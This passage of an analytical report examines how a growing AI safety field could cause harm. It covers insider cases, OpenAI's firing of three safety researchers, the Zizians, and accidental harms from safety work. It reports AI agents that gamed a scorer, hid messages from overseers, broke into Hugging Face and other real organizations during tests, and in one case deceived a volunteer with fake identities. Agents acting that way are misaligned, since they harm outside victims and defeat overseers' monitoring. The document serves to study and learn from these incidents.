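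The suspicion of spying has weakened since the arrest. The director of national intelligence had said the case had national security implications, but in November prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. The judge, who had refused bail in October because he thought Alfozan might flee, then agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. However, a prosecutor said at the same hearing that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer, though an engineer might have some of that for his job. The trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027, but the defense plans to ask for a delay.

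There was some reason to suspect a foreign government. In 2022 a court convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia, after prosecutors said he had sold private information about the kingdom's critics. But in both the Ding and Alfozan cases, officials claimed more about foreign espionage than their evidence has so far supported. Counting spies at AI companies from arrest announcements would therefore give too high a number.

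OpenAI said it had no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, he needed little more than a building badge and a search tool the company gave its staff, so guarding the weights more closely would not have stopped him.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

The dismissals followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. METR evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research does AI safety research. Of the three dismissed researchers, Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the nonprofits, Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang had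 publicly supported slowing down the most advanced AI. All three were on teams that dealt with safety or with making models follow human intentions.

They were also worried about some new AI model designs that hide more of the model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of misbehavior. In September an article claimed that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used one of these designs, and OpenAI suspected a leak.

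OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to an outside safety researcher, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. The outside researcher was Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to October 1.

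OpenAI says the fired researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company told NPR they did so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a public statement on October 9, OpenAI described "a significant breach of trust" that the researchers had not mentioned in their own account. It also denied that their safety warnings played any part in the decision to fire them, and said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns.

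The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons and never put in writing which information they had mishandled. Korbak says he lost his job over how he communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organizations. In an open letter, the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that board members and executives had supported his work with outsiders. He wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests (Associated Press, 2026).

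In Wang's case, the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but her access remained. According to her account in Financial Express, she then opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately. All three deny leaking information about the new designs to the press and say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

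It's hard to judge between these accounts from public information. Wang admits to opening the email, so the dispute in her case is mostly about whether an honest mistake justified firing her. The disappearing messages don't settle much, because a leaker would use them, but a security-conscious person might also use them for any private conversation. They also make it harder for OpenAI to prove a leak and for the researchers to disprove one.

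OpenAI's silence about the details is ambiguous too. In the critical commentary *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi accepts that a company may have legal, ethical and practical reasons not to explain a dismissal, but notes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers because of OpenAI's track record. Balesni himself later sounded less certain about the motive. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, part of him hoped that it was only a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people after a difficult summer.

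Even if OpenAI is right about the facts, this may not have been misuse. OpenAI suspected the three of passing design secrets to a safety researcher, not of selling them to a competitor. Someone who leaked a design because it made AI harder to monitor would probably have meant to protect the public, as the staff of *The Progressive* did with their article on the hydrogen bomb. The leak might still do harm by letting other companies copy the design, which would be another example of the unilateralist's curse.

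OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, Leopold Aschenbrenner belonged to the team responsible for keeping future superintelligent AI under control, and Pavel Izmailov had spent time on that team. Aschenbrenner says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He had also been one of the people at OpenAI most worried about theft. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo warning that China could infiltrate the company, and he later shared it with some board members after an outsider hacked OpenAI.

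### The feared chilling effect

In their letter, the three researchers wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to do things that had been a normal part of the job a week earlier. They said staff no longer knew what they could discuss with outside experts, and asked OpenAI to set out clear rules. They also feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. Wang later said that employees might be too afraid to tell auditors what was happening.

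Such silence could be harmful. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a letter from 20 Democratic members of Congress. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

There is little direct evidence about how staff have reacted. In the commentary, thezvi observes that current OpenAI employees had said nothing publicly about the firings, which might be a sign of fear. But employees rarely comment on a colleague's dismissal, especially when a company is treating it as a security matter.

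In its October 9 statement, OpenAI said it agreed with the researchers about keeping models monitorable and would bring in outside assessors. Later that month, it announced that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. OpenAI had therefore not cut METR off, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

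Anthropic also agreed to give METR staff nearly the same access as an employee. It told its own staff to share information with them, except about model architectures, which it said were likely to leak. OpenAI's investigation centers on the same kind of information. A clear rule like this would at least let employees know when they were breaking it.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the members of Congress sent their letter on October 29. They asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why sharing it was a firing offense. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted answers by November 13.

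### Violence by people with strong beliefs about AI

The most serious violence linked to people on the edge of AI-risk circles involves a group known as the Zizians. Associated Press' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) describes the group as cultlike and its members as young computer scientists who came together around radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and artificial intelligence. The article links the group to six deaths since 2022: those of a landlord in California, the parents of one member, a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont and two of the group's own members.

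As of January 2026, most of the criminal cases were still awaiting trial. Prosecutors had charged one member with murdering the Border Patrol agent, and she had pleaded not guilty. They had charged another with killing the landlord, and two more were awaiting trial over an earlier attack on him. Authorities describe Jack LaSota, a transgender woman known as Ziz, as the group's apparent leader. The Associated Press listed trespassing, weapons and drug charges against her, along with a federal charge of being an armed fugitive. In November a judge allowed her to represent herself in the federal gun case (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*).

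The link to the AI safety workforce is weak. The news reports describe the members' beliefs about AI but no jobs in AI safety, and none of the alleged crimes involved an AI model or access to an AI company. The victims outside the group were a landlord, a couple and a law enforcement officer, none of whom had an obvious connection to AI. It's also unclear how much the group's ideas about AI contributed to the killings, since it had other radical beliefs and a violent dispute with a landlord.

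The case is still relevant to field-building, because recruiters spread ideas as well as skills, and ideas can change people's motives. But counting these deaths as a harm of field-building requires evidence that contact with ideas about AI risk made the members more violent. Nobody has shown this, and we can't infer much about the thousands of people who have taken AI safety courses from a few people in one unusual group.

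### Estimating a rate from so few cases

Any count of insider cases depends on someone noticing the harm and making it public. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, so if a company quietly fires an employee for theft, the case may never be counted. The total also depends on whether it includes accusations from civil lawsuits, such as xAI's claim that an engineer who moved to OpenAI took confidential files with him. Counting every such claim would make insiders look much more dangerous than counting only convictions.

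Detection can also take a long time. Police arrested Ding in March 2024, nearly two years after he began copying files. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks before a routine check found the device. Both men allegedly made copies, which investigators could find, but someone who only read and remembered confidential material would be much harder to catch.

Five people told Reuters, for a story in The Indian Express, that anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separately, under strict controls, and that the main repository does not contain model weights.

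Randy Watt, a security consultant, told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." His firm sells threat assessments, and he gave no data, so the true ratio could be higher or lower.

The number of people who could have caused harm is also uncertain. More than 1,380 employees of AI companies signed a petition for slower AI development, and Wang guessed that they made up 8–10% of everyone working at the leading companies, which would mean a total of about 14,000 to 17,000 people today. The total was smaller a few years ago. An illustrative average of 10,000 people over the five years from 2022 to 2026 gives 50,000 person-years of work. If Ding and Alfozan were the only two cases and Alfozan were guilty, the rate would be one case per 25,000 person-years.

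The safety workforce has been much smaller, with perhaps 4,000 person-years of work since 2017 on the narrow headcount. If safety staff produced cases at the same rate as other insiders, we would expect only 0.16 cases in that time, with about an 85% chance of none. So even having no cases would not show that safety staff are more trustworthy than other AI employees.

A clean record also can't rule out a fairly high risk. Suppose no safety worker has deliberately caused harm in those 4,000 person-years. Such a record would still have a 5% chance of occurring if each person's yearly chance of causing harm were as high as about 1 in 1,300. At that upper limit, a field of 1,000 people would have roughly three cases every four years. If half of all cases went undetected, the limit would double to about 1 in 670. These figures cover any deliberate harm serious enough to come to light, such as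 theft. The risk of a catastrophe must be far lower, but long periods without an attack can end suddenly, as they did with the anthrax letters of 2001.

Safety staff may also have different motives from other insiders. Ding stood to gain a company and a career from what he stole. The disputes over Korbak, Balesni and Aschenbrenner were about sharing information with other researchers, apparently with no prospect of profit. An investigator looking for debts, secret business interests or foreign contacts might have found reasons to worry about Ding once he had started, but would have little reason to flag someone who leaked a document out of conscience.

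## How can well-meant safety work cause harm by accident?

Between April and July 2026, AI models broke into the computer systems of real organizations during tests of how dangerous the models were, though the testers meant no harm. Researchers can also cause less visible harm when a technique or finding meant to make AI safer speeds up the development of dangerous systems or helps someone with bad intentions.

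The tests were risky partly because evaluators sometimes have to remove a model's safeguards, creating a version that is never released to the public. In a cybersecurity test, they often switch off the filters that block attacks, give the model a hacking task and let it work in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from other systems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Warning signs appeared at OpenAI about six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during training runs in May, agents began leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, although OpenAI had not enabled either. One of its teams saw signs of both in late May. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and security staff rebuilt it. The leaders of that response didn't know that agents had been using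 the service as a message board.

OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity tests, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the next day its investigators linked the alert to the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

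Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. The agents expected the scorer to check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way, but the version OpenAI was using didn't, so the attack gained them nothing.

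Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and left. But during the busiest period, over 90% of the agents on the message board quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that agents did so even though they recognized that the attack was wrong and outside their task.

People at OpenAI had made several choices that allowed this. They ran the tests without the protections the company puts on its public products. OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. Many agents had also received impossible tasks by mistake. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. What one team saw in late May also didn't reach the people who needed to know in July.

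OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because the company has since tuned its monitors to spot the kinds of behavior that occurred in the incident. No outsider has confirmed it. Wijk and colleagues agreed to study only the agents' behavior, not OpenAI's safeguards or response, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Most of what is known about the human mistakes therefore comes from OpenAI itself, although it had little reason to invent failings.

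### One testing firm and four AI companies

OpenAI's announcement on July 21 led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest cases to April. All six runs involved test environments from Irregular, a security-testing company.

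In four runs, the made-up company that Claude had to attack shared its name with a real website. Claude attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of data. In the fifth, Claude published malicious software on a public registry. It stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. In the sixth, a model that couldn't reach its intended target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one.

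The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, identified its targets as real in all four of its runs but continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but then rejected it. The newest, an internal research model, stopped after determining that its target was not part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this pattern hopeful but warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

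Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet. It blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew about the open connection. Either could have found it by testing the connections beforehand or watching the logs during the runs. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how far they act as their developer intended). That seems fair for the runs in which Claude mistook real systems for part of the exercise, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company that it had recognized as real.

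On August 4 OpenAI disclosed a similar case, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. In a test with Irregular, its models had broken into a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the models had internet access by mistake. But a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the test environments in these cases had internet access for realism, and that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If so, someone had allowed internet access on purpose, and the mistake was failing to make sure that everyone knew.

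Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error, in contrast to the Hugging Face case, where an OpenAI agent found its own way onto the internet. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, a Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the company that ran the test. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular, according to a news story that Willison links to. The public accounts of the Meta and Google cases give much less detail than those of the Hugging Face case about what the models did and who was supervising them.

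All four failures involved the same firm's test environments, so they can't be treated as independent. One misunderstanding about internet access may have been repeated across several clients. The number of AI companies that have reported an incident is therefore poor evidence of how common such mistakes are among testers in general.

### The British tests

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven AI models. It left the internet connection open to measure what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have, and it also switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations.

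Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent, which was using Mythos 5, created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into approving the code, but the volunteer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but admits that in several cases this depended on someone being alert, and that there was no technical barrier to stop a more capable agent.

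The testers at AISI had given the agents a way out of their sandbox, so the agents didn't break out of it. ComplexDiscovery points out that escaping a sandbox and acting outside the task are different problems. A stronger sandbox might have helped OpenAI, but it would have made no difference at AISI.

AISI says it made several mistakes. In earlier years it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and it did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. That error can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. General security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on July 28, three days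 after the behavior began, and staff shut everything down within an hour.

The choice of model mattered too. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. These percentages are rough because the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left instructions online that later agents found and used.

### Would more staff have raised or lowered the risk?

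A larger safety workforce can run more tests, and it can also check them more carefully. The expected number of accidents is

T × p × m,

where T is the number of test runs, p is the chance that an agent tries something harmful outside the test, and m is the chance that nothing stops it in time. Suppose testers carry out 100,000 runs a year, p is 1 in 10,000 and the existing checks stop half of all attempts. That gives five accidents a year. If new staff double the number of runs, it rises to ten. If they also add a second check that catches half of what the first one misses, it falls back to five.

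The 2026 cases suggest that p varies widely between tests. Agents attacked or tried to attack real targets in about 1 in 12 of AISI's runs, while Claude broke into real systems in about 1 in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic reviewed. The comparison is crude, since AISI also counted failed attempts and had given every agent internet access. But the rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, which is far more than the number of testers could plausibly change. OpenAI reports a similar effect within one test, where the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave it the instructions and software used for ChatGPT.

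Even when testers have to leave those protections off, they can limit which systems the model can reach, monitor it as it works, and give it a safe way to stop when a task is impossible, but people are needed to carry out these precautions.

Computing power probably limits the number of test runs more than hiring does. OpenAI's experiments in July launched tens of thousands of agents, and no company has enough people to supervise that many one by one. If computing power is the main limit, an extra person adds more to supervision than to testing, as long as the employer assigns them to supervision.

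Even so, more people would not have fixed every failure. At OpenAI, someone noticed the problem in May, but the information went no further. Extra observers would have helped only if they had known whom to tell and that person could have stopped the tests. OpenAI has since set clearer rules about who can halt a run. For the most serious alerts, staff must now normally pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI has also moved employees from other work to security, safety and alignment.

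Anthropic found all three of its incidents within a day of starting to look. Hiring a large team of reviewers in the spring would have achieved little if nobody had thought to check whether the models were online. But AISI had to build the monitoring it lacked, and an extra engineer might well have helped with that.

Adding new organizations, unlike adding employees to existing ones, creates more working relationships in which people can misunderstand each other. If four AI companies all use one testing firm, there are four such relationships. If each company uses three firms, there are twelve, though a mistake at one firm would then affect a smaller share of all tests. A fast-growing field will probably produce new testing groups with little experience of containing the latest models, and the 2026 incidents involved organizations with far more experience than a new group would have.

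Better supervision may also stop being enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack think security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. If they are right, the field needs researchers who can train models to stop when they should, as well as security staff.

The accidents must be weighed against what people learned from the tests. AISI discovered that a model would deceive real people without being asked to, and discovered it early enough to warn others. Without the tests, the companies would have had to guess which safeguards their models needed. The known damage so far is small by comparison: stolen credentials, some private data and a lot of cleanup. But the most capable models will need testing most, and each test will carry more risk because those models can do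 more damage.

### Four ways that safety research can backfire

Safety research can do harm even when no test goes wrong. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe four ways that alignment work could make large-scale risks from AI worse. They wrote for governments and charities that might fund this work, and they remain confident that the work is very beneficial overall if funders take precautions.

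In their rough ranking, the greatest danger is that alignment work may advance AI's abilities more than it advances safeguards, which they call the relative progress problem. For example, interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, might help researchers detect deception, but a team that found a way for models to handle longer texts said that interpretability research had inspired its work. A safety grant can also pay for ordinary AI development if an applicant describes the project in safety terms. Funders would struggle to spot this because the two kinds of work need similar skills and equipment, and experts often disagree about which one a project is.

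Safety work can also lead people to believe that a model is safer than it is, and so to take fewer precautions. AISI's tests seem to be an example. AISI says it was previously unclear whether models with alignment training needed explicit instructions not to deceive people or misuse the internet. The training made these instructions look unnecessary, and Mythos 5 then behaved in ways that AISI had not anticipated. Guest and colleagues recommend using outside auditors, being open about which techniques might stop working on more capable models, and keeping the ability to withdraw a model after release.

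The dangerous valley, as they call it, is less intuitive because the safety work succeeds and people are still worse off. Suppose releasing a model would bring its developer a benefit of 10 and society as a whole, including the developer, a benefit of 30. An accident would cost society 1,000, of which the developer would bear only 100. The developer will release the model if the chance of an accident is below 10%, but society comes out ahead only if it is below 3%. Safety work that lowers the chance from 15% to 5% would therefore lead the developer to release a model that, on average, leaves society worse off.

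Now suppose that the chance of an accident is 20% at first, so the developer keeps the model to itself. Safety researchers cut the chance to 5%. The developer releases the model, and society gains 30 but can expect to lose 50. If the researchers cut it to 1%, society can expect to lose only 10 and the release is worthwhile. The harm comes from stopping halfway while the developer bears a small part of the cost. Regulators could prevent it by blocking releases that are too risky for society, and companies could guard their models better so that a more reckless group can't steal and release them. (If several developers can each decide to release such a model, the unilateralist's curse makes matters worse.)

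The remaining danger is the bad principal problem. The principal is whoever the AI is aligned with, and if that person wants to do harm, a more obedient AI is more dangerous. Guest and colleagues give an example of this obedience from an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to avoid harm. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. Nobody claims that OpenAI planned to release the model in that state.

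An AI that follows its developer's wishes would refuse to help such a user if the developer wanted it to. This does not protect against a malicious developer, or against someone who removes the safeguards from an openly available model. Guest and colleagues therefore look for remedies outside alignment research, such as keeping large amounts of computing power away from malicious groups, limiting the open release of the most powerful models, and making society harder to attack.

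These problems can arise even when every recruit is trustworthy. Research that makes models more obedient does the same good and harm whether or not the researcher is trustworthy. The good and harm depend on which project the researcher chooses and who can use the results.

### Did training on human feedback speed up AI?

The best-known accusation that safety work has caused harm by accident concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones those people prefer. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique, but it also makes models more helpful to users.

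Critics can use this to argue that a technique meant to make AI safer left everyone with less time to prepare for dangerous systems. Their reasoning is that a model that does what people ask is easier to sell, and the income pays for training a more powerful one. Useful models also help engineers build their successors, and a successful product alarms competitors. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's parent company Alphabet reportedly declared a "code red" and put much more effort into AI products.

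Defenders of RLHF can reply that it also teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which the early GPT-4 had not yet learned to do. Guest and colleagues cite Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, for the idea that it may be most valuable as a building block for more advanced safety methods. They also doubt that capability gains are a major side effect of alignment work in general, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable.

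That last argument is weaker for RLHF, which became a central part of commercial chatbots, than for a stray insight from interpretability, but a version of it still applies. AI companies had strong reasons to make their models follow instructions, so they would probably have found RLHF or something like it themselves. The safety researchers are therefore responsible only for the time they saved. If the companies would have needed another year, the harm is at most a year of faster progress, and less if they were also waiting for better chips or more data. The earlier discovery also gave everyone an extra year of experience in training models to refuse.

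Nobody can know whether companies would have taken a month, a year or five years to develop RLHF on their own. It's also hard to tell how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF and how much came from the underlying model and the convenient chat window. The critics are probably right that RLHF sped up AI products, but it's much less clear whether it made the world more dangerous on balance. Anyone who thinks the companies were already close to the same idea has little reason to worry about it.

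For new recruits, a more practical question is which safety work companies will do without them. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback. None dealt specifically with the safety of interacting AI systems or with controlling a model that might be working against its developer. Companies may have done such work without publishing it, but Delaney and colleagues also saw little commercial reason for them to do much more on interacting systems.

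Two years later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. Published research had neglected this kind of problem, though more research on interacting systems might not have prevented the attack. A recruit who works on such a problem is less likely to do work that a company would have paid for anyway, and less likely to produce something that mainly improves a product.

### Whether to publish

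Researchers who find something dual-use have to decide whom to tell. Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes share such a finding only with people who are building safeguards for powerful AI systems. Government institutes like AISI and industry groups like the Frontier Model Forum could pass it on. Defenders could then use the finding without it reaching everyone who wants to build more capable models or attack existing ones.

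How much safety research should be kept secret depends on which harm one fears. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability research fairly safe to publish. They are more cautious about some research on making models resist attacks, since it could teach attackers how to defeat the defenses. But if the main worry is faster AI progress, interpretability may be the riskier of the two, because it could suggest better model designs.

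Guest and colleagues think that restricted sharing will often be the wrong choice, because it conflicts with scientific openness and makes a finding harder to check and build on. Withholding a technique to solve the relative progress problem might slow down dangerous AI, but it might also leave the technique's flaws undiscovered and give a few people a false sense of security about a safeguard that doesn't work.

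Secrecy is also easy to abuse. A company may withhold a safety finding because publishing it would help competitors, but claim to be acting out of caution. Delaney and colleagues list commercial disadvantage among the reasons for not publishing, along with national security and the inconvenience of writing a paper. It is hard for outsiders to tell which of these reasons led a company to withhold a finding.

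Events in the summer of 2026 provided unusually direct evidence that disclosing incidents helps. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents, and Anthropic found three. The two victims it could reach had not noticed the break-ins. If OpenAI had kept quiet, those victims might never have learned that someone had their credentials. Anthropic urged other companies to review their tests, and within a week OpenAI and Meta had disclosed cases involving Irregular, though it isn't clear from their announcements whether Anthropic's appeal was the reason.

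This is mainly an argument for publishing what went wrong, which doesn't require publishing instructions for repeating it. Anthropic promised to release one lightly edited transcript and held back the others to protect the victims, and OpenAI told the affected software's maker about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited. Outside investigators may still need the full details. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

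Restricted sharing also gets harder as the field grows, because the risk of a leak, like the risk of misuse, rises with the number of people. If each person who knows a finding has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 18% with 20 people and 87% with 200. Sharing a finding with "the AI safety community" may have been reasonably discreet when that meant a few dozen people, but sharing it with thousands is close to publishing it. A group that wants to keep a finding confidential would do better to choose recipients by name, based on who needs it to build a defense.

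## What can go wrong when recruits bring money, start companies or change sides?

Most philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025 came from one couple, Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. They provide most of the funds for Coefficient Giving, which gave the field about $400 million that year. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists donations totaling roughly $550 million, though many of its figures are best guesses and it may count some money twice. At $200,000 per worker, $400 million would pay for 2,000 people for a year, which is more than the number of people in the whole field by a narrow count.

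Someone with that much influence can do a lot of harm just by being wrong. Suppose 1,000 researchers each choose a project, and each has a 10% chance of choosing one that does more harm than good. About 100 projects will be harmful, and the other 900 will probably outweigh them. If instead one donor chooses all 1,000 projects using a single theory, which has the same 10% chance of being wrong, the expected number of harmful projects is still 100, but there is a 10% chance that all of them are harmful. Company founders pose a similar risk because their staff all work towards the goal the founders chose.

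A very rich recruit was already powerful, but joining the field leads them to use that power on AI. They can then make expensive mistakes about AI, which they couldn't if they gave only to art museums.

### Three companies that began with worries about AI

Concern about dangerous AI helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had warned about the dangers of superintelligent machines before the company started in 2010. He and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through a conference run by the Singularity Institute, one of the first AI safety groups. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who later became a major funder of AI safety, invested too. Elon Musk, who said he wanted to keep an eye on the technology, also invested.

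After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Musk worried that one company would control the most powerful AI. In 2015 he helped found OpenAI, a nonprofit that was supposed to develop AI for everyone's benefit. Musk and other backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI has since said it received less than $45 million from him and a little over $90 million from other donors.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, about a fifth of those donations. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from influencing OpenAI's approach to safety through this partnership, rather than from the money itself.

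Anthropic's seven co-founders all came from OpenAI, where many had held senior positions. They say they left to build a company that put safety first from the start, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. Moskovitz also invested, as did the Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures, which planned to give away $100 million in 2026 to make AI safer.

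Musk helped start OpenAI because he distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought they could do better. Both cases resemble the earlier model of two racing developers, in which a developer that believes its own system would be safer has a reason to finish first.

### Did they speed up AI or make it safer?

Critics say that people who feared a race to build powerful AI helped start one. OpenAI showed how much language models improved as they got bigger, Google and others tried to catch up, and Anthropic added another competitor. Safety funders supplied money early on, when it was hardest to find. The field also supplied staff. The 80,000 Hours job board has listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, including some with no obvious connection to safety.

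Anthropic's founders, by contrast, have said that the best way to keep powerful models safe is to develop them first, with safety in mind (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*). On this view, somebody was going to build these models anyway, so it's better if their builders are worried. They can study the most capable models, show that safeguards are affordable and tell governments what is coming. Anthropic has also lobbied for regulation, though its critics accuse it of using safety and regulation to gain power and raise its own value.

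Even if Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, its existence may not make the world safer. Suppose two developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a more careful third developer enters with a 0.5% chance. The total risk rises from about 2% to about 2.5%. It returns to about 2% if the newcomer gets the other two to cut their own risk by a quarter, and falls to about 1.5% if the newcomer drives one of them out of business.

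Some evidence suggests that careful companies influence others. For example, OpenAI and Meta disclosed break-ins by their models soon after Anthropic did. But competition also pushes companies to release models quickly, and nobody has measured which effect is bigger. The acceleration is easier to see because new products are more noticeable than accidents that didn't happen.

How much safety-minded founders and donors sped up AI probably depends on when they acted. In 2010, few investors took a plan to build general AI seriously, so DeepMind's early backers may have made a real difference. By 2021, several rich companies were already training large models, and one more probably changed the pace less. Progress also depended on faster chips and on academic research unconnected to the safety movement. Safety-minded founders and donors therefore likely brought powerful AI forward somewhat, but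 it very likely would have arrived without them.

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI looks worse now than it did in 2017. A commenter on a recent post by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker calls it "fairly terrible" in hindsight and wants the organization to reflect publicly on what went wrong. But OpenAI had other wealthy backers, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, so OpenAI might well have succeeded without the grant. The board seat may also have been worth something. Still, the grant shows that $30 million and a board vote can give a funder much less control than it expects.

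### The donor whose money came from fraud

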